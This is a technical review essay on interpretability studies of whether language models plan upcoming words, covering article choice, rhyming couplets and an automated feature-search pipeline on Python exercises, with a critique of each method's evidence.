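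Every model had a recall above 0.8 for "a". For "an", only the 14-billion-parameter model exceeded 0.8. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had lower but nonzero recall, and the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models always predicted "a" instead.

Hanna and Ameisen then traced the predictions with transcoders. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for accounting are active at "is". They activate features that promote "accountant" or its first letters, and these activate features that promote "an". The accounting features aren't used only for planning. In a Spanish version of the task, the corresponding features responded to the English word for the planned noun, even though the article depends on the gender of the Spanish noun.

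To test whether these features matter, the researchers set them to zero on items the model had answered correctly and multiplied them by five on items it had got wrong. Where "an" was the right answer, zeroing the features made it less likely and boosting them made it much more likely. Neither change did much on items that needed "a", presumably because "a" is the default and the model can produce it without knowing the noun. Boosting the same number of randomly chosen active features didn't help.

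Boosting also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so they evidently have some of the same mechanism. When these models wrongly wrote "a", far fewer features for the noun were active than when they correctly wrote "an". They seem to fail partly because they don't represent "accountant" strongly enough by the time they choose the article.

There is a less interesting explanation for all this. The direction that an "accountant" feature writes to the residual stream might happen to overlap with the output vector for "an". If $z$ is the feature's normal activation, $c$ its new one, $d$ its direction, and $u_{\text{an}}$ and $u_{\text{a}}$ the output vectors of the two articles, the feature would directly change the difference between their logits by roughly

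$$(c - z)\; d \cdot (u_{\text{an}} - u_{\text{a}})$$

The model would then write "an" more often without any intermediate step from the noun to its article. Hanna and Ameisen checked this by repeating the interventions with all other features frozen at their original values, which leaves mainly this direct effect. Zeroing now did less harm, and boosting hurt about as often as it helped. Most of the original effect must therefore have passed through later features, probably including those that promote "an".

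### Whether "an accountant" is one phrase

Even if all of this is true, the model might store "an accountant" as a unit, so that "an" is just the first part of a phrase it is already writing.

Hanna and Ameisen reply with their subtraction task, in which the verb depends on the answer. A stored phrase such as "is 1 dog left" is a less plausible explanation for the choice of verb there. Models with at least 8 billion parameters always chose "is" when it was correct. Features for "1" were often active before the verb and activated features that promote "is". Zeroing and boosting the features for "1" changed the verb much as in the article task. Freezing the other features again weakened the effect, though less than it had for articles.

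The reply is good but not conclusive, because features for "1" were more common than features for larger numbers, and a "1" feature might do little more than mark the answer as singular.

The results of Maar and colleagues for Gemma3 27B don't settle it either. When the right answer was 3 and they steered towards 1 at the question mark, the model wrote "is" in 9.4% of cases and "1" in 9.0%. When they steered in the opposite direction, it switched to "are" in 52.8% of cases but never wrote "3", so steering can change the verb without producing the intended number. A single prompt could also account for nearly all of the 9.4%. There seem to have been only ten test prompts for each answer, and on one of them, about seven keys of which four were lost, steering produced "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time.

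Another of Hanna and Ameisen's experiments arguably answers the objection better, although they ran it for a different reason. They strengthened the noun features from the article task while the models continued fragments of TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The noun often appeared, but seldom with "a" or "an" directly before it. If the features represented the whole phrase, we would expect the article to appear with the noun.

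The pattern partly extends to Chinese, where the researchers suppressed the noun features of one sentence and strengthened those of another. The models then produced the other sentence's measure word in 20% to 52.2% of cases, and larger models generally did so more often. Freezing the other features cut the effect roughly in half. The pattern did not extend well to Spanish. Recall of the feminine article "la" never exceeded 0.6, the models had few features for the planned nouns, and changing those features had little effect. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that Qwen-3 isn't very good at Spanish.

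The objection also matters less for the 2023 comment than for a theory of planning. A model that retrieves "an accountant" as a phrase still has to represent "accountant" two tokens before writing it. That would be the activity with a lead of 2 that the commenter asked for, even if nobody would call it reasoning backwards from a goal.

### Couplets in Qwen-3

An article is a single short word, so Hanna and Ameisen turned to rhyme for evidence of longer plans. They had Qwen-3 32B write 985 first lines on 43 topics. Each of the smaller models then completed the couplets, always taking its most likely token. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% counting shared vowels as rhymes.

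Next they took couplets that did rhyme, up to 100 per model, and traced what caused the last word. The larger models showed little sign of preparation at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending became active. These features directed attention back to the end of the first line, and attention heads brought the rhyme sound forward from there.

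Suppressing the end-detecting features reduced rhyming to below 20% in all but the smallest model. Strengthening them early in the line made the models rhyme more than two tokens too soon, sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". The models therefore seem to look up the rhyme late, which agrees with Ma and Rui's patching results for the same model family.

Even so, the sound could have influenced earlier words. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen steered the rhyme features at the end of the first line, multiplying the original features by −3 and adding those of another couplet at seven times their usual strength. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the words in between also changed more than they did under resampling.

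The decisive comparison was between the two versions of the second line. Call the original version, without its last word, $c_0$, and the steered version $c_s$. The researchers gave both to the steered model and measured how often it completed each with the new rhyme $r'$. Backward planning predicts

$$P(r' \mid x, \text{steering}, c_s) > P(r' \mid x, \text{steering}, c_0)$$

where $x$ is the first line. The two rates came out about equal. The model reached the new rhyme about as easily from a line it had written for the old one.

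With the steering switched off, the steered lines led to the old rhyme about 60% of the time and the original lines nearly 100%. This difference is weak evidence of backward planning, because the researchers had kept only couplets that already rhymed, and a model that always takes its most likely token will finish the same line with the same word again. They do note that the results for the two largest models lean toward backward planning.

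The negative result has weak points too. The rule used to find rhyme features, which relied on short tokens that share a vowel or a final consonant, missed a fair number of them. Some features for the old rhyme may therefore have stayed active and kept shaping the line. The comparison may also be insensitive, because the model can still read the new sound from the first line when it gets to the last word. That cue is so strong that a line only slightly favouring the new rhyme might make no visible difference.

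### Features that prepare a short phrase

In a few of the 14-billion-parameter model's couplets, however, a feature that promotes one specific word was active a little before the model wrote that word. For example, a "night" feature was active before the phrase "in the night". These features are the closest thing in the study to what the commenter described.

Hanna and Ameisen call them "say X" features and tested them on 100 story openings from TinyStories, where the model presumably had no such word prepared. They raised each feature to between three and seven times its usual activation, then checked whether the output contained the word, whether it made sense, and whether the model had changed the preceding words to fit. Strengthening the "night" feature changed one story's continuation from "She saw a cat and started to follow it" to "She saw a cat in the night". Strengthening the "dream"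 feature often produced "recurring dream" or "American dream".

Larger models were more likely to produce the word and more likely to adapt the context. But even at 14 billion parameters, only about 10% of outputs met all three conditions. The results also depended heavily on steering strength. A Claude model judged whether the text made sense and agreed with human judgements on 80% of a sample. Its judgements of whether the context had adapted were too unreliable to use, so the researchers made those by hand.

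"In the night" and "American dream" are stock phrases, so the phrase objection applies more strongly here than it did to the article. Hanna and Ameisen themselves suggest that these features may work by promoting familiar word sequences that end in the target word.

### Finishing the line without the rhyme in view

Maar and colleagues approached the same problem by hiding the first line. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma2, Gemma3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, mostly in both base and chat versions. Claude wrote 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight". Twenty of these served as test prompts, and each model completed each prompt 50 times.

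In their regeneration test, they take the second line by itself, delete its last word, and ask the same model to fill it in. Given only "And stood for years, enduring every", the model has no way to tell that the word should rhyme with "brick". If it still tends to choose words ending in "-ick", the line must favour them. The estimate of chance is how often words from the other nine families turn up in the same slot. For a line $c$ written to rhyme with family $F$, the test therefore asks whether

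$$\hat p(F \mid c) > \frac{1}{9}\sum_{F' \neq F} \hat p(F' \mid c)$$

On average, all 23 models passed.

The test handles the problem that most lines suit their last word. If a model ignored the rhyme until the end of the line and only then looked for a match, its lines would lead equally well to every rhyme family, and regeneration would stay at chance. The researchers also included lines that had failed to rhyme, so they weren't selecting for lines that happened to work.

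Topic could still produce a false positive. A first line about a bird's wing will probably lead to a second line about birds, and "sing" is a likely ending for that line whether or not anything has to rhyme. Steering helps to separate topic from rhyme. For families $F_1$ and $F_2$, the steering vector at layer $\ell$ and position $i$ is

$$s^{(\ell,i)}_{F_1 \to F_2} = m\left(\bar x^{(\ell)}_i(F_2) - \bar x^{(\ell)}_i(F_1)\right)$$

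where each $\bar x$ is the average activation over 85 first lines that end in that family, and $m$ is 1.5. The researchers add the vector at one token only, choosing the layer and position with the greatest effect.

With this vector, Gemma2 9B completed the line about the bird's wing with "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" instead of "Soaring above where true joy will sing". In nearly all the models, steered lines ended in the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymes. The steered lines also passed the regeneration test for the new rhyme family at close to the usual rate, even though the first line still ended in the old family, so the original topic can't explain the result. But the vector might introduce its own topic, since many "-ight" words relate to light and darkness.

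The test is less informative about how early the preparation starts. Because it removes only the last word, a line can pass just because it contains "bathed in a golden", a phrase the model might have settled on only a few tokens before the end. Deleting the last four or five words and letting the model rewrite them without seeing the first line would give a better idea of how far ahead it prepares.

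Maar and colleagues also measure timing by finding where in the second line the steered and unsteered models' predictions first clearly differ. In one couplet from Gemma3 27B, steering changed the most likely next token right after the first word, from "it" to "all", though the overall change in probabilities was still small. An early influence isn't always a good sign, because some models produced the rhyming word before the line should have ended. Models that pass the regeneration test on average can also write individual lines with no preparation. For example, one of Gemma2 9B's unsteered attempts to rhyme with "brick" was "And stood for years, a testament to stick."

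### Articles in 23 models

In their tests on questions, Maar and colleagues paired nouns that need different articles, such as "eye" and "heart", and built steering vectors from 13 questions about each noun. Steering the model towards "heart" on a question about eyes should make it write "a" more often and "an" less often, and this happened in all 23 models. The noun itself was harder to change. On questions that strongly suggested one answer, the steered model produced the other noun much less often than it did when asked that noun's own questions.

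The experiment doesn't establish which word influenced which. A vector made from questions about "elephant" and "whale" might affect the choice between "an" and "a" directly. Once the model has written "an" in answer to "What large mammal is endangered?", it is more likely to write "elephant" because the article rules out "whale". The researchers controlled for this in the subtraction task by supplying the verb themselves, but they don't report a similar control for the nouns. Hanna and Ameisen's frozen-feature test makes a direct effect on the article less likely in Qwen-3, but nobody has run it on the other model families.

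### How the rhyme reaches the words in between

Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, usually in the lower layers. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The Gemma3 27B result agrees with Ma and Rui's patching results.

In Gemma3 27B, Maar and colleagues also prevented later tokens from attending to one or both of these positions. When both were blocked, the model could no longer do the task well. When only one was blocked, it still rhymed and its lines still favoured the rhyme, though regeneration was highest when the model could attend to both. The model therefore seems able to use either position when choosing the words of the second line.

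A sparse feature in layer 20 of Gemma2 9B is active on words that rhyme with "night". In a sample of 100 couplets, it was also systematically active at the newline after the first line, but not at the one after the second, when no rhyme was due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B showed no such activity at the newline, and Llama doesn't respond to steering there. The Gemma feature has the timing the commenter had in mind, but it represents a sound rather than a word, and the model has just read that sound.

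The researchers took the direction of the "night" feature, subtracted the direction of a feature for words like "deep", and added the result at the newline after a line ending in "weep". The model then ended the next line with an "-ight" rhyme in 832 of 1,000 attempts.

The study's most direct evidence for backward planning comes from four couplets in the same model. In the one about the brick house, the unsteered model continued "enduring" with "every trick". When steered towards "-ain", it preferred "sun and rain". Two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, accounted for most of this change. Giving an otherwise unsteered model the outputs those heads had under steering recovered 59 to 93% of the shift in logits between the two continuations across the four couplets. In the couplet where the final preference for the new continuation was weakest, the model still favoured the original, even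 though the heads had recovered 66% of the shift.

Both heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they affect the prediction only at certain points, usually towards the end of the second line. The MLPs in layers 30 to 39 then convert the heads' output into particular words. Replacing the outputs of those MLPs with their steered values reproduced nearly the whole effect.

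At "enduring", some neurons in these MLPs presumably help to turn the sound "-ain" into a preference for "sun", three tokens before "rain". In a search based on output, they would look like ordinary next-word neurons for "sun", even though they are active because of a rhyme that hasn't come yet. Maar and colleagues didn't examine individual neurons. They also chose places where steering made a large difference, so these four examples show that this can happen, but not how often.

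### Why the two studies disagree

Both teams tested Qwen-3 models on couplets, so the choice of model can't fully explain their disagreement. Their methods differ in almost every other respect.

| | Hanna and Ameisen | Maar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | 23 models from four families, 1 to 32 billion |
| What they steer | Rhyme features at the end of the first line, found by a rule that misses some | The whole activation, at the best layer and position for each model and rhyme pair |
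| When the model supplies the last word | It can see the first line, and steering is on | It can't see the first line |
| What the line has to beat | The line written without steering | The average for other rhyme families |

The regeneration test is the more sensitive of the two. Without the first line, the words in between are the only clue to the rhyme, so even a slight preference for words that fit will show up over 1,000 couplets. In Hanna and Ameisen's comparison, the model's input still includes the first line, so the same preference has to improve the rhyming beyond what that line already makes possible. Their steering was also weaker, succeeding about 40% of the time, while the steering vectors in the regeneration test nearly matched most models' normal rhyming rate.

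The teams also set different thresholds. Maar and colleagues use the word "universal" because they found effects in the expected direction in every model they tried, but they say that planning is weaker in small models and describe their findings as consistent with Hanna and Ameisen's. Recall of "an" is a much stricter measure than a shift in how often a model writes it, because the noun has to outweigh the model's preference for "a" on most items. The prompts may also have contributed, since the questions came after two worked examples, one answered with "a" and one with "an", whereas the Qwen-3 prompts had a single randomly chosen example.

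Some of the remaining difference comes from how the papers define planning. Hanna and Ameisen require a context that licenses the planned word, and they call their definition "stringent" in an earlier version of their abstract, *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*. Maar and colleagues count any word with the right sound and require only that the line make it more likely. When they tried to steer the models towards a specific word, such as "night" rather than "light", they changed its probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. They suggest that planning for a specific word may emerge only in larger models.

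"Universal" still seems too strong. Jacopin tried similar steering vectors in Gemma 2 2B, and they produced the target rhyme less than 0.5% of the time for each of 20 rhyme groups. The prompts and steering details differed, so this doesn't refute the result for 23 models, but it suggests that the effect is fragile in small models. Qwen-3, however, may be a poor choice for studying rhyme planning, because in Maar and colleagues' tests the chat version of Qwen3 8B rhymed slightly less well than that of Gemma3 1B.

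The teams' results on chat training also differ. Maar and colleagues found that it generally improved rhyming and planning scores. In Hanna and Ameisen's tasks, base models were slightly better at choosing "an", and chat models were much better at choosing "is". Hanna and Ameisen attribute this to training data, since the "an" task resembles ordinary text and the "is" task involves arithmetic.

Both sets of results would make sense if the rhyme usually had little influence on most of a line and these models prepared for it in the last few words. Regeneration would detect that preparation, and the late look-up that Hanna and Ameisen traced in Qwen-3 could produce it. It is still odd that their steered lines favoured the new rhyme so little more than the original lines did, even in the two largest models, where there was a slight difference. Running the regeneration test on the same lines would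 show whether the preference was that weak or was mostly hidden by the first line.

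## Running the search automatically over whole outputs

In the experiments on articles and rhymes, the researchers already knew which word to look for and roughly where a model would have to prepare it. Nainani and colleagues tried to search without knowing the word or how many tokens ahead the model prepares it, since this isn't known for most text. Their method goes through a finished output one token at a time and checks whether any sparse feature already promotes a later token and also helps cause the model to produce it. They ran it on Gemma-2-2B with the carrot couplet and 60 programming exercises.

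### Two criteria

Suppose a feature in layer $\ell$ is active at position $i$ and writes to the residual stream along a direction $d$. The model is about to write the token $y_n$ and later writes $y_m$, so $i < n < m$.

The first criterion is future-token encoding. Multiplying $d$ by the unembedding $W_U$ gives every token a score, and the later token has to be among the $K$ highest:

$$y_m \in \mathrm{top}_K\left(W_U\, d\right)$$

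The second criterion is precursor influence. The researcher subtracts a multiple of the direction,

$$h^{(\ell)}_i \leftarrow h^{(\ell)}_i - \alpha\, d, \qquad \alpha > 0$$

and lets the model write the rest again. For some value of $\alpha$, this has to change the next token $y_n$, change at least one token between $y_n$ and $y_m$, and remove $y_m$ from the output. If one feature meets both criteria, Nainani and colleagues say the model is planning for $y_m$ at that position and layer.

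The "an" neuron from GPT-2 Large would probably fail the first criterion for "apple", because it promotes only the article.

### Narrowing down the candidates

Testing every feature at every position would take far too long. Nainani and colleagues put the number at about 4.2 million tests per prompt, for 26 layers, 16,000 features per layer and 100 tokens. Those numbers actually multiply to about 42 million. The pipeline reduces the work in five steps:

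1. Estimate from gradients how much each feature contributes to the next token. Keep the smallest set that recovers at least 60% of the model's prediction when all other features are set to zero. This leaves 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of layer, feature and position.
2. Discard features that don't promote any later token. Group the rest into clusters that promote the same token, with about 50 members each.
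3. Subtract a whole cluster's directions at once, at several strengths, and check for precursor influence.
4. For each cluster that passes, work backwards through the positions where it is active, removing one member at a time. The earliest member whose suppression still deletes the later token marks the start of the plan.
5. Test the remaining features again directly before the later token. A feature that has an effect only there counts as improvisation.

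The whole study took about 250 GPU-hours, about 240 of them for steering. Testing clusters instead of single features cut the compute needed for steering by a factor of roughly 50.

The first step may be less selective than it looks, because most features are inactive at any given position and suppressing an inactive feature has no effect. Nainani and colleagues describe autoencoders that allow 32 active features per layer and position. A 300-token coding prompt would then have about 250,000 active combinations, and the circuit would keep around one in ten. However, Google DeepMind (2024) reports that the same public collection of autoencoders, Gemma Scope, uses a design called JumpReLU, which doesn't fix the number of active features, so the true proportion is uncertain.

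### What the pipeline found

Gemma completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No cluster met both criteria at any point in the line. Nainani and colleagues then manually inspected the circuit behind the word "habit", which had about 26,000 feature positions. One group of features responded to sounds such as "/et/" and another to compulsion, as in "had to grab" or "must". Features promoting "habit" had a causal effect only at the last token before the word. The researchers' working hypothesis is that the sound and the idea of compulsion combine late to select "habit", which would explain how Gemma produced a sensible rhyme without planning it.

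A negative result from this pipeline could just mean that the autoencoders missed the relevant features. But Jacopin later ran a test that doesn't depend on features, patching the newline's whole state in the base version of the same model, and also found no detectable effect on the rhyme.

The coding exercises came from MBPP, a collection of 974 short Python problems with tests. The researchers took the first 60 that the instruction-tuned model solved. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and found no clear rule separating the two groups. The model could switch between planning and improvisation from one token to the next. The researchers don't break down the other 36 problems, so 13 out of 60 isn't an estimate of how often the model plans.

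They then gave the 24 classified problems to the base model, which had no instruction tuning. It solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. If its six failures had been spread at random over the 24 problems, they would all have fallen in the planning group only about 1% of the time. This suggests the two groups really do differ, though the difference might be difficulty. A longer program gives the pipeline more chances to find a feature that passes, and longer programs are presumably harder for the base model too.

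The base model seemed to do some planning even when it failed. On a problem asking for the $n$th tetrahedral number, the correct formula contains $n+2$. By the pipeline's criteria, the base model was planning for the "2", but also for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the features for the minus sign, the model wrote the correct formula. They conclude that instruction tuning improves the choice between plans rather than creating the ability to plan. However, the autoencoders were trained on the base model, so they may represent the tuned model's features less accurately.

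### From "sorted" to "1"

In their simplest example, the model has to sort a list of tuples, such as pairs of a school subject and a mark, by the second item. It writes `sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`, where the "1" selects the second item because Python counts from zero.

The word "sorted" is token 294. An opening bracket and "marks" follow, then a comma at token 297, which makes room for another argument. The text continues with `key=lambda x: x[1`, where "1" is token 305. When Nainani and colleagues ran the pipeline on the prediction of the comma, the pipeline found features that promote "1" and traced them back to a layer 0 feature at "sorted". That feature ranks "1" above every other token, 11 tokens before the model writes it.

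The researchers then suppressed the features for "1" with a coefficient of −80. The model wrote a closing bracket instead of the comma and ended the function. The next token changed, the tokens that had followed the comma were gone, and "1" never appeared, so the case meets all three conditions. The program sorts by subject name and fails the tests. Nainani and colleagues infer that the model writes the comma because it is planning to write "1".

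But the closing bracket explains everything after it, since it leaves nowhere to put a key or an index. Suppressing a feature that only signalled "another argument follows" would produce the same result. So would a strong push that happened to favour the closing bracket for some other reason. All three conditions can follow from one changed token, so meeting all three is much weaker evidence than it appears.

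Holding the text fixed would help here. A researcher could suppress the feature at "sorted", supply the original text up to "x[", and measure the probability of "1". If that probability hardly changed, the feature had affected the digit only through the comma. Nainani and colleagues don't report such a test.

A second check would be to change the exercise so that the program has to sort by the third item. If the feature represents the planned index, a feature for "2" should then replace it. That would be surprising in layer 0, where a feature has access to the token "sorted" and only one layer of attention.

 

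### What a list of promoted tokens can show

Reading a feature's direction through the unembedding leaves out the effect of every layer in between. That is reasonable near the top of the network but doubtful in layer 0, whose output passes through 25 more layers. Two of the three planning cases that Nainani and colleagues describe in detail trace back to layer 0.

The other one is the tetrahedral number, where the plan for "2" supposedly begins at "find" in the instructions. Up to that point, the model has read only that it is an expert programmer and has to write a function that finds something. Another exercise in the study, about divisible tuples, opens with the same words, so every activation at "find" is the same in both. The model hasn't read the word "tetrahedral" yet, so the feature can't be a plan for the tetrahedral formula, even if suppressing it disrupts that formula.

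The researchers also reported the suppressed token in this case inconsistently, as "2" in the main text and "1" in the appendix. If the appendix is right, the case fails the third condition, because the new output, `tetrahedral_number(n-1) + 1`, contains "1" twice.

Digits cause a more general problem, which is that some matches will occur by chance. Nearly every program contains a "1" or a "2" somewhere, and the pipeline compares each feature's top tokens with every later token, not with one chosen in advance. Jacopin measured a similar rate for rhymes, counting active features that had at least two words from the rhyme group among their top 20 tokens or pointed closely towards the target word. At control positions in the middle of a line, between 0.03% and 2% of features qualified, depending on the model and transcoder. At Gemma's rate of 0.28%, a circuit of 25,000 features would contain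 about 70 that qualify, more than enough for a cluster. The rate for "1" in code could be quite different, but without measuring it, we can't tell how surprising a match is.

The readout can also miss a representation of the word, such as an early feature for accounting that acts mainly by activating other features. The rule in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* would catch some of these features, since it also uses the texts that activate a feature. Nainani and colleagues also report the opposite error, in which some features passed both criteria although only one of their top ten tokens was related to the program.

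Their most convincing case is in a later layer. When asked for the largest number that a list of digits can form, the model begins with `digits.sort()`. Just before the model writes "digits", a feature in layer 17 promotes "sort", a word that isn't in the prompt and that the model writes about three tokens later. With the feature suppressed, the model wrote a coherent but wrong program that looks for the largest single digit. This is close to what the 2023 commenter described. But "sort" may also have been a plausible way to start the line, in which case the feature could be an ordinary next-word feature, promoting a word the model nearly wrote there.

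### Plans that the criteria exclude

Precursor influence requires a changed token between $y_n$ and $y_m$, so at least one token must separate them. In "an accountant", the planned word comes directly after "an", so the second condition can't hold when the model is about to write "an". The shortest lead the definition allows is therefore three, although Nainani and colleagues say that it works at any distance. The definition would exclude one of the best-supported examples of backward planning simply because its two words are adjacent.

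The definition also excludes plans that don't affect the words in between, such as a representation of "Austin" at "Texas". Nainani and colleagues have no category for forward planning alone, and their first step would remove the "Austin" feature if it contributed nothing to "is".

The 60% threshold has a similar effect on weaker contributions. The circuit keeps the features that matter most for the next token and can ignore the rest of the prediction. A feature that matters a little now and a great deal ten tokens later, as one would expect of pre-caching, is among the most likely to be removed. Because the pipeline removes many of the candidates before testing them, it can't show whether pre-caching is rare.

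The search can also miss a plan that only shifts probabilities. The researchers selected problems using the model's most likely token at every step. If suppressing a feature lowers the chance of a word from 90% to 55%, the model still writes the word, and the feature fails the test. Comparing probabilities would be more sensitive than comparing finished programs.

### Strong steering and the "can't say" cases

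The published examples use coefficients from −60 to −100. Because these are not multiples of the feature's own activation, applying them can go well past removing the feature and drive the model away from the token. It can also break the output. In one example, the model filled the page with quotation marks, and in another it repeated "the" over and over.

Nainani and colleagues put such cases in the "can't say" class, along with cases where the later token is already in the prompt. This avoids some obvious mistakes, but it also removes much of what a model is likely to plan for when writing a program, since coding prompts contain function names, brackets and test values that the solution will use again. An output can also be damaged without being gibberish. The tuple case passes because closing a bracket too early still gives valid Python.

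The pipeline tries several strengths and accepts a cluster if any of them works, which gives each cluster several chances to pass. Steering random clusters of the same size at the same strengths would show how often clusters pass by accident. Jacopin's controls suggest that accidental passes could be a problem for common tokens, since random steering often made words such as "that" 10 to 200 times as likely, though from a tiny starting probability. The best strength also varied 25-fold between combinations of model and transcoder, so no single setting is likely to suit every feature.

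### Running it on plain neurons

Hanna and Ameisen mention that circuit tracing may be possible with neurons alone, citing Arora and colleagues. A neuron version of the pipeline would need no autoencoders, so it would avoid their reconstruction errors. It could also run directly on the tuned model.

The first step would have to use the activations of the MLP's hidden units, before the output weights mix them. GPT-2 Large has about 18 million of these activations over a 100-token prompt, most of them nonzero, but gradients can score them all at once. Nainani and colleagues averaged gradients over ten steps between zero and the actual activation. The method Arora and colleagues prefer needs only one backward pass and can work from a single prompt, without a matched counterpart. The search could set each discarded neuron to its average value instead of zero, which is less likely to put the model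 in a state it never normally reaches.

It would make sense to score neurons by their effect on the later token, with the text held fixed, as well as on the next token. That would keep plans like "Austin" and many of the weak contributors that the 60% threshold discards.

Identifying the tokens a neuron promotes takes more care than it does for sparse features. In many recent models a neuron's activation can be negative, and the neuron then promotes the tokens at the bottom of its list instead of the top. In the middle layers, the Jacobian lens would work better than the plain unembedding. Even with these adjustments, grouping neurons by promoted token would probably give messier clusters than grouping sparse features, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

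Steering would still take the most compute. Setting a group of neurons to their average values would avoid the arbitrary coefficient, and random groups of equal size would provide the missing control. If a model spreads the information over a couple of hundred neurons, as Llama did for subject-verb agreement, a single neuron will rarely change the output. The fourth step already removes members of a cluster one at a time, so the same procedure could measure how many neurons an early effect on a later word requires.
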